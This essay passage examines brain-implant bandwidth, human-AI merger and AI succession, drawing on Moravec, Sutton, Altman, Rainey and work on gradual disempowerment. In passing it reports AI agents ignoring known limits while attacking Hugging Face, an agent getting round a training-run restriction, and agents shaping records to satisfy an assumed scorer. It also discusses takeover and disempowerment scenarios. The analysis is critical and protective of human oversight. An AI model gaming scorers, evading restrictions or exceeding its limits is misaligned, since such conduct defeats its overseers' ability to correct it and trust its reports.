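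The fingers might be slowing the typist down, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without seeing it. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, and a record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to memorise one, a rate of about 12 bits per second with hardly any movement. Contestants who memorise shuffled cards reach about 18 bits per second. The senses gather about a billion bits per second, and Zheng and Meister can't explain why the brain uses so few of them.

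Ten bits per second is a rough figure. The paper's table gives 28 to 45 for reading, depending on how researchers measured it, and 39 for speech in 17 languages. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the estimate omits what the brain does unconsciously, such as constantly adjusting the body while walking. Counting that could give a much higher rate, though Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) quotes him as calling the findings on conscious tasks "airtight". Matt Angle estimates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that keeping one's posture alone takes about 465 bits per second. Angle runs Paradromics and would benefit if people needed faster interfaces, yet he too thinks the 10-bit finding undercuts the idea that input and output hold people back.

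Sauerbrei's objection is sound but doesn't help Musk much. People instruct AI systems through deliberate choices, and a system could learn little about what someone wants done from a high-speed record of her balance.

A better objection is that all these measurements come from behaviour, so the brain might contain a faster stream of plans that no one has measured. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, leaves this open but considers very large gains unlikely. Brains evolved to control bodies, and the timing of their rhythms has barely changed across mammals whose brains differ in size by a factor of thousands. A stream of plans running a thousand times faster than behaviour would be far outside what such a brain evolved to produce.

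### What a tenfold faster link would change

Counting each character as one bit allows a rough comparison between people and AI. The figures below assume six characters per word, including the space, and four characters per token, the unit of text a language model produces. Model speeds vary widely, so 100 tokens a second is a round number for illustration.

| Channel | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
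| Typing, by hand or with the fastest Neuralink participants | 40 words a minute | 4 |
| Speaking | 150 words a minute | 15 |
| Reading | 250 words a minute | 25 |
| An implant ten times faster than typing | 400 words a minute | 40 |
| One AI model writing | 100 tokens a second | 400 |

With the faster implant, the model would write 10 times as fast as its user instead of 100 times as fast. If a company ran a thousand copies of the model, the ratio would fall from 100,000 to 1 to 10,000 to 1. The user would get the full benefit only if she could compose 400 words a minute, well over twice the speed of ordinary speech. Zheng and Meister joke that typing through a Neuralink may end up about as fast as talking on the phone. A healthy person can already dictate at that speed, but reaching it would be a large improvement for someone who types 22 words a minute through an implant.

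The faster output link also wouldn't speed up reading. In one hour, a model writing 100 tokens a second produces about 240,000 words, which take 16 hours to read. Musk emphasizes how fast people can send information more than how fast they can take it in, but someone supervising an AI system spends most of her time taking it in. Nobody knows whether an implant could ever speed up understanding. Jiang argues that nobody could upload a physical skill such as piano playing, because it depends on a particular person's hands, senses and practice, but he leaves open whether an implant could write facts into memory.

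### Reading a brain is not the same as taking instructions

Implants may collect information about a person faster than she can express it. Jiang separates what a device can record, what software can decode from the recording, and what the person would confirm as her own message. The brain can activate several candidate words before settling on one, and people can prepare actions and then cancel them. An AI agent that acted on everything it could decode might send an angry reply that its user had thought of and decided against.

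Confirmation makes a message the user's own, but it takes time and so limits the speed of the link. With Neuralink's speech system, for example, users previously had to press a physical button to start and stop decoding. Engineers have now tested software that detects from brain activity when the participant wants to speak. This matters a great deal to people with ALS, who may lose the ability to press a button, but the software's criteria then determine what counts as wanting to speak.

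Software contributes to the message too. In the BrainGate trial, a language model turned the decoded letters into coherent text. With an error rate of 1.6%, the model looks like a good spelling corrector. A faster system that relied more on prediction could supply more of each sentence, and a user might accept its wording as what she had meant to say.

### Whose goals travel along the link

Musk's tree analogy is about a gardener who already wants the tree to be happy and lacks only information. A faster link could give an AI system like that useful information about what people want and prevent some misunderstandings. But an AI system with other aims could use the same information to predict what its user would accept or which arguments would persuade her. More information also wouldn't stop a system from ignoring limits it already knows about, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging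 Face did.

Musk describes the Neuralink device as both reading and generating electrical signals, and said that triggering the right neuron could make someone smell a particular scent. In the same interview he agreed that AI might one day help restore a person's lost memories by creating "the most probable set of memories". The company or AI system that chose those memories would have more power over that person than anyone ever had over Otto, who could at least compare a suspicious notebook entry with his own handwriting. Someone with a convincing false memory would have nothing to compare it with.

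Inverse quotes Musk as hoping for a digital layer "vastly more intelligent than the cortex" that still coexists peacefully with it. A faster link between the two doesn't ensure peaceful coexistence, which is the hard part.

### How little bandwidth control needs

A slow link doesn't prove that people have lost control, either. With 20 yes-or-no answers a person can pick one option out of about a million, and at 10 bits per second that takes two seconds. A judge can free a prisoner by speaking one sentence, and a board can close a factory with a vote. Jiang explains that such short messages work because the speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation, so a few words only have to point to what both of them know. Musk made nearly the same point about internet memes, which convey a great deal because people already know the template. He suggested that slow communication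 might be healthy, since it forces people to decide what matters most.

For a short instruction to work, the system has to understand it and comply, and the person has to know when to give it. OpenAI took more than two hours to stop the September training run in which an agent got round a restriction. An implant that let someone give the order ten times faster would have saved only a few seconds, while better monitoring or a rule that stopped the run automatically could have saved hours.

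Short instructions leave much of the power with whoever prepares the options. A manager who picks one of three plans written by an AI system has made a real choice, but the system determined which plans she could choose from. To check whether it left out a better plan, she would need time, knowledge and perhaps a second opinion, none of which an implant provides.

### What the machine gains

A symbiosis has to benefit both sides. People would gain help from a more capable AI system, and for now they can improve AI systems by catching mistakes and supplying knowledge the systems lack. Neuralink also gains data from its participants, and has begun training its decoding software on more than 50,000 hours of their brain recordings, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. But once a machine can do better without a person's corrections, a fast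 connection to her no longer improves its performance.

Musk's answer is that humans could be a "source of will", supplying the purposes that the digital layer carries out. This would give people a lasting role, but one that needs hardly any bandwidth, since people rarely change their basic purposes and can state them in a few sentences. Musk also says this might happen "in a benign scenario", in which AI is already trying to make people happy. An AI system that accepted human purposes would follow them even if people typed them slowly on a keyboard, while a system that rejected them would have no reason to look for them in anyone's brain.

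The bandwidth argument is strongest as a point about speed. If an AI system has to wait for a person's decision at every step, a company that keeps her involved will be slower than a competitor that removes her. A faster link between her and the system would narrow that gap. But most of the delay comes from reading and thinking, which an implant that speeds up only her output doesn't shorten. If she needs ten minutes to understand a proposal and six seconds to type her answer, an implant that made the answer instantaneous would cut the wait by about 1%.

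## Would succession be a continuation of humanity?

Imagine a furniture maker called Hartley & Daughters. Ruth Hartley founded it in 1960, and for decades her family designed the chairs, bought the timber and did the accounts. Then the firm installed an AI system to order timber, and later added agents to set prices, design chairs and hire staff. Each system was quicker than the relative it replaced, and rival firms were automating too. Today no Hartley works there, owns shares or has any say. The firm still uses the family name, keeps Ruth's drawings and sells more chairs than ever.

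In 1980 the firm had constitutive continuity with its founders because they were still working parts of it. Now it only descends from them, which is ancestral continuity. The claim that humans are already cyborgs is about constitutive continuity, but most people who welcome AI succession as a continuation of humanity are talking about the ancestral kind.

### Machines as our children

Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for ancestral continuity in *Mind Children*. Humans pass on both genes and culture, he wrote, and culture now changes much faster, though it has so far needed human brains to carry it. Moravec predicted that once machines can design and repair themselves, culture will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, in a world he called "postbiological". He expected the machines to work for people for a while and then, like grown children,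 leave to seek their own fortunes while humans "silently fade away". He thought very little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about humans and would benefit from doing so.

This argument assumes that the valuable part of humanity is information, which a machine can hold as well as a brain can. But having information about something isn't enough to continue it. Hartley & Daughters has every drawing Ruth made, yet it might never build one of her chairs again. Similarly, a historian doesn't continue the Aztec empire by knowing more about it than most Aztecs did.

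Moravec also described how individual people could join their machine successors. He imagined a robot surgeon working inward through a conscious patient's brain, one thin layer at a time. For each layer, the surgeon writes a program that behaves the same way, and the patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program. When the patient can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the tissue. At the end, the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. Moravec held that a person is the pattern of processes in the head and body, and that the rest is "mere jelly".

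The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, doubts that this kind of transfer would work. Even if a program could copy a brain's connections, she argues, the person's consciousness or identity wouldn't necessarily move to the computer. A copy could run while the original was still alive, and the original would hardly think she had become her copy. Moravec's gradual procedure avoids having the original and the copy exist at once, but philosophers disagree about whether replacing someone slowly preserves her any better than replacing her quickly. Even if it does, it preserves only the people who have the operation, and most of the machines Moravec expected to inherit the world would be new minds.

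### Sutton's argument for welcoming successors

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, asked in a 2023 talk on AI succession why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. He suggested celebrating them as an extension of humanity's greatness.

Richard Sutton gave a fuller argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so humanity can't agree on how the world should be run. He argued that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to digital intelligence or to augmented humans is inevitable.

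He counts augmented humans among the possible successors, so he treats merger as one form of succession, whereas Musk offers it as a way to avoid being left behind. Suppose Ruth's grandson Tom got an implant that made him as fast as the firm's agents. A Hartley would be back in the boardroom, but Tom's cousins would have no more power than before.

The claim that greater intelligence brings greater power is doubtful for individuals, since the cleverest people rarely run countries. It is more convincing when the gap in intelligence is very large. Humans, for example, decide what happens to chimpanzees. Even if succession is inevitable, that is no reason to welcome it. Death is inevitable too, and people still care a great deal about when and how they die.

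Sutton welcomes succession because he thinks people can choose how to see AI systems. They can take pride in them as offspring or be horrified by them as strangers. The Hartleys could call the pricing agent Ruth's grandchild, but this wouldn't make the agent treat her any better. Sutton partly allows for this. He compared preparing for succession to teaching children good general principles, and he said that any change should be voluntary.

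That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. The Hartleys agreed to every step because their rivals had automated and they feared bankruptcy. If competition can push people into a handover that none of them would have chosen freely, their agreement doesn't show that it was voluntary in the sense that matters.

### Merging to avoid being replaced

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict, so he wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He thought superhuman AI would arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. Humans could then either be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade into a side branch of evolution, or work out what a successful merge looks like. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario".

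Altman also believed the merge had already started. His evidence was that phones control people, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. He admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist and had become extremely addicted to the internet. In these examples, people lose control to systems that serve somebody else, so they are a poor precedent for a team whose members look after one another.

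Altman said that merging could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". But friends can still want incompatible things, and belonging to the same species has not stopped humans from fighting wars with each other. In Altman's picture, people would be safe because the AI cares about them, and it could do that without a merge.

The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix, who spent years building AI, made a similar case at the 2026 TED conference in Vancouver. In *Why humans should merge with AI*, the podcast version of his talk, he urged people to "eat the AI". In a news article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), he predicted that someone at work will get a brain chip first, and that everyone else will hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete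 with".

This may be a good forecast, but it describes people accepting surgery under pressure. The advantage also might not last. If Ruth's daughter got an implant to keep up with a rival's director, and the director then got a better one, the daughter would be behind again, and both would have had surgery without gaining on each other.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says of merging with AI that if people need brain surgery merely to survive a threat from their own technology, they have perhaps made a mistake. He proposes instead building AI systems that are uncertain about what people want, which gives them a reason to ask, accept correction and let people switch them off. Nobody yet knows how to build highly capable systems that reliably behave this way. But merging doesn't avoid this problem, because an implanted system with the wrong aims would be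 harder to switch off than one in a data centre.

Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who would be allowed to merge and who would own the computers that uploaded minds run on. Torres expects the richest people in technology to keep everyone else out. That may be too pessimistic, since mobile phones were once a luxury and billions of people now have one. Ownership is the more serious worry, because whoever owned the computers could pause, alter or delete the people running on them.

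Torres also argues that uploaded people would have no bodies, never age and be able to share memories, so they would form a new species of "digital posthumans". Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even the future Altman considers good would end in human extinction. This undermines the case for merging as an escape from replacement, because biological humans would be gone either way. It doesn't prove that such a future would be bad, and Moravec would probably accept the description of it as extinction without alarm. Altman has since changed his emphasis. Torres reports that he wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them.

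### Humans as parts of a new individual

Phoenix called the merger of humans and AI "the next major transition", a term from evolutionary biology. In some of these transitions, living things that used to reproduce separately became parts of a larger individual that reproduces as a unit. For example, single cells formed bodies, and two ancient microbes formed the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend.

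The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in 2025 that humans and AI might go the same way. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs in people's growing dependence on AI and in the feedback loop in which people train AI systems that then change people's behaviour. In one possible future, humans would supply reproduction and energy while AI would serve as the information centre. They call the idea speculative and think the outcome depends mostly on how societies govern AI.

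*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) sets strict conditions for such a transition. Combinations of humans and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so that natural selection acted on each combination as a whole. Today's language models don't meet these conditions. Developers retrain and update them, but the models have no offspring, and a chatbot user's child doesn't inherit a chatbot descended from the parent's.

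Rainey describes two ways this could change. AI systems might start to reproduce and evolve by themselves, and then form lasting partnerships with humans. Or societies might adopt a rule that every child receives an AI system derived from those of its parents. Rainey had already pointed out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that this requires only copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's. Neither has happened, so the merge that Altman thought in 2017 was already a few years old is not yet a merge in the biological sense.

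Companies might also begin to evolve by natural selection. They vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily produce offspring that resemble them. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system, somebody could copy the system to another town, where it would recruit new staff and run a similar firm. The original firm might then have hundreds of descendants, and competition would favour those that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey thinks such firms would probably choose, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the system.

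Rainey also warns that the lineage that starts a transition may not end up in charge. When two microbes combined to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. He writes that the human origin of AI "would confer no protection", because selection acting on the combined entity does not depend on where its parts came from.

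In *Reporting back from TED 2026*, Benson (2026) quotes Phoenix as saying, "Mergers that succeed leave descendants. Mergers that fail leave fossils." By that standard, mitochondria did extremely well, since they have descendants in nearly every animal and plant cell. Hochberg says that a human–AI transition would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since in many transitions the parts lost their autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of life. He may be right about the history, but the bacteria that became mitochondria had no plans or friendships to lose. Biologists can predict which combinations will spread, but that doesn't show whether it is good to be part of one.

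Another of Rainey's examples, transmissible cancer, shows how little descent can preserve. The cells of these tumours pass from one animal to another. One such cancer, which affects dogs, began in a single animal thousands of years ago and is still spreading. Its cells descend from that dog and carry much of its DNA, but nobody would say that the dog had survived, or that the tumour preserves what was valuable about it. People who defend succession on grounds of descent therefore have to explain what else the successors would inherit.

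A human-AI combination that qualified as an evolutionary individual might still not have a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats this as a separate question and asks what further organisation a single mind would require. So even if the kind of transition Rainey describes succeeded, that wouldn't by itself make it true that "we are the AI".

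### Still inside the firm, but no longer needed

Suppose the firm keeps Tom Hartley on to greet visitors and sign letters that an agent has written. Hartley & Daughters again contains a Hartley, so it has constitutive continuity of a sort. But his resignation would barely affect how the firm runs.

Schneider describes how people could end up in such a position on a much larger scale. She expects AI services, data centres and users' devices to join up into what she calls global brains, networks that process information and may develop goals of their own. People would be nodes in these networks, supplying data and receiving responses that change what they do next. She thinks many people are already nodes through social media. A global brain might remain under an organisation's control, which she calls being "leashed in", or it might come to act independently.

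She adds that parts usually lose some freedom when they form a larger system. A cell in a body can't do everything that a free-living cell can, and in return the body can do things that no cell could. People accept a similar trade when they join a community. But a citizen can complain, vote or emigrate, while a person who is a node in one of Schneider's networks may not know where the network ends or how many networks she belongs to.

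Schneider doubts that using a laptop extends a person's mind, though she thinks a well-integrated implant could. On her view, then, a laptop user can be part of a global brain even though that brain is not part of the user.

Schneider can't tell whether such a network already exists, but she expects one within five to ten years if current trends continue. Her definition is loose enough that people could disagree about whether a large technology company already qualifies. Her point about parts holds either way, since it applies equally to Tom.

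Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), explain how people could lose their influence without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, shop and protest, and partly because these institutions need human workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, and people's loss of influence in one area causes losses in others. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits lobbying for laws that suit it, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible and that this would be a catastrophe for humanity.

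Hartley & Daughters used to train local teenagers, pay for the school's workshop and give relatives time off when their children were ill. It did this partly out of kindness and partly because it needed carpenters. Nobody decided to stop being kind when the agents took over, but the firm had one fewer reason for each expense, and its rivals had already cut similar spending.

An optimist could answer that people can have power without working. If the Hartleys had kept 60% of the shares, they could have replaced the board without knowing how to make a chair. Spreading ownership widely, and giving people AI agents that loyally represent them, might preserve human influence in an automated economy. But shares are only worth something while courts and governments enforce the owners' rights, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would also weaken courts' and governments' reasons to enforce them.

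### Why a blurred line doesn't help

People who are relaxed about succession often argue that if no sharp line separates a person with a notebook, a person with a chatbot and a system with hardly any person in it, then no step between them can be the one at which humanity is lost. Similarly, nobody could name the day when Hartley & Daughters stopped being a family firm.

The argument proves too much. The same reasoning would show that no man can go bald, because losing one hair never makes a man bald. The size of a change does not depend on how gradually it happened, and today's firm differs from the firm of 1980 just as much as it would if the family had left overnight.

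Small steps of the same size can also have very different consequences. Suppose the family made 40 kinds of decision and handed over two a year for 20 years. The first handover left them with 38, and they could have taken the two back if they regretted it. The last one left them with none, so they could no longer decide to take anything back. Anyone who looks only for a sharp line between human and machine may miss the point at which people can no longer reverse the handovers, which may be easier to find. That point depends on practical matters, such as whether anyone still knows how to do the work and whether the system would comply if they asked for it back.

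The blurred line does count against some alarming claims. If the change is gradual, people who rely on AI for many things have not already been replaced, just as the Hartleys were still running their firm after the first handover.

### Values instead of parts

A better argument for succession is that human beings have never had a fixed set of parts. Reading altered people's brains, and most readers of this report depend on tools that their great-grandparents never saw. We don't think humanity has been lost because office workers differ from medieval peasants. If people's identities have always changed with their tools, it seems arbitrary to insist that a future civilisation must contain biological humans. What matters may be whether it carries our values forward.

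Suppose Ruth Hartley founded a family firm and promised to repair any chair she sold, for free, for as long as it lasted. A firm with no Hartleys that keeps the promise has a better claim to be continuing her work than one directed by her grandson that has quietly dropped it. Anyone who agrees has accepted that human parts are not what makes a continuation worthwhile.

But the defender can no longer appeal to descent. A rival firm with no connection to the Hartleys could adopt the same promise and would also be carrying on her work. So the fact that AI came from us, or learned from what we wrote, is no evidence that it would carry our values forward. People would need to judge that from how it behaves.

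An AI system's words would not be enough to show that it held human values, because a chatbot can already describe those values better than most people can. Its behavior would be more telling when acting on a value meant giving something up and nobody seemed to be watching. An auditor at Hartley & Daughters would look for chairs that were expensive to mend and whose owners were too old or too poor to complain. Testing AI systems this way is difficult when they can tell that they are being tested. The agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI shaped some of their records to satisfy a scorer they only assumed was there.

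The values would also have to survive many successors, since each AI system may help to design the next. Suppose each new generation has a 1% chance of losing something essential that nobody later restores. The chance that everything essential survives 100 generations is then 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. A hundred human generations take about 2,500 years, but AI systems replaced every six months would go through that many in 50. Human values drift too, but every human generation is born with much the same needs and attachments, which tend to bring people back to concerns such as looking after children. AI systems have no known equivalent. However, a machine can store its values exactly, so its designers might reduce the risk to far below 1%.

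Some human values also concern particular people. Ruth started the firm to support her family as well as to make good chairs. If it now makes excellent chairs while her grandchildren go hungry, it continues only one of her aims. Most parents want their own children to live well, and a civilisation of happy machines wouldn't satisfy that wish if their children had no place in it. How a successor treats living people who are no longer useful to it is therefore an especially revealing test.

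People also disagree about values and change them by arguing. Ruth revised her instructions whenever her daughters talked her out of something, so the firm would lose this process if it followed her 1960 instructions to the letter. If it let its agents do all the revising, the instructions could still change, but her daughters would no longer have a say. At least one value, human self-government, can continue only if people stay in charge.

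In Moravec's thought experiment, a patient whose brain is being replaced by a program can press a button to compare the program with the original tissue before letting the surgeon go on. If AI succeeded humanity, there might be nobody left to make the comparison. People would therefore have to test their successors while they could still refuse, which gives even those who would welcome successors with the right values a reason to delay.

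It is also unknown whether AI successors would feel anything. If they felt nothing, they might maximise something they called happiness in a world where nobody was happy. Whether that would be a continuation of humanity depends on the nature of consciousness, and no amount of good behaviour by AI systems would settle the question.

### What the extended mind thesis implies about a takeover

The extended mind thesis can make succession seem more alarming, although people cite it to make succession seem less so. Clark and Chalmers wrote that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If the notebooks, phones and workshops people think with are literally parts of them, a system that took control of those things against their will would be taking control of parts of them. Someone who believes that humans are cyborgs in this sense should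 therefore find a takeover of their tools more disturbing than someone who thinks the tools are only tools.

Suppose Ruth is now 90 and her memory is failing. She still goes to the workshop every morning and can build a chair there, because she has spent 60 years arranging the tools, labels and pencilled measurements in the order she needs them. One night the firm's system reorganises the workshop to save space, and the next morning she can no longer build a chair. No one has touched her, but if the workshop was part of her mind, the system has done something close to damaging her brain.

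Chalmers compares stealing a phone that is part of its owner to assault, and J. Adam Carter and S. Orestis Palermos take the same view of deliberately damaging one. Matilda Carter (2025), in *Relational equality for extended minds*, agrees, and argues that people whose minds extend into their surroundings have an interest in nobody stealing, destroying or manipulating the external part. She applies this to landlords and tenants, companies behind cloud software, and care homes that people with dementia are forced into. In each case one party has the power to rearrange what another thinks with, and that power is much of what makes these cases wrong.

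The argument has limits. Carter stresses that the threshold is high, so few of the things people use would count as parts of their minds. An AI system that ran every company and government but left everyone's notes and phones alone would not be assaulting anyone in this sense. Losing an external part can also be good for its owner. In an episode of *Black Mirror* that Carter discusses, a man cuts out an implant that records everything he sees, because replaying his memories is ruining his life. But he chooses to remove it, whereas Ruth had no choice about losing her workshop.

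It is hard to see how the firm's system belongs to Ruth if it can rearrange her workshop against her wishes and she can do nothing to it in return. A defender of merger might say that the system is part of her, so the reorganisation was her own mind changing itself and nobody interfered with her. This would make sense if she could have vetoed the change. But calling the system part of her even if she could not would turn every manipulation by a trusted device into her own decision, as Gertler's case of Elsa and the demon suggests.

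People who reject the extended mind thesis can still use a weaker version of the argument. Carter points out that everyone has an interest in surroundings that support the kinds of thinking their aims require, whether or not those surroundings are part of anyone's mind. On the embedded view, Ruth has lost an important support rather than a part of herself, but the system has still wronged her.

This weaker version also covers people born after a handover. Ruth's great-granddaughter might grow up in a world already run by AI systems, with no workshop to lose. She would still need surroundings that helped her pursue her own aims, and she would depend on the systems in charge to provide them.
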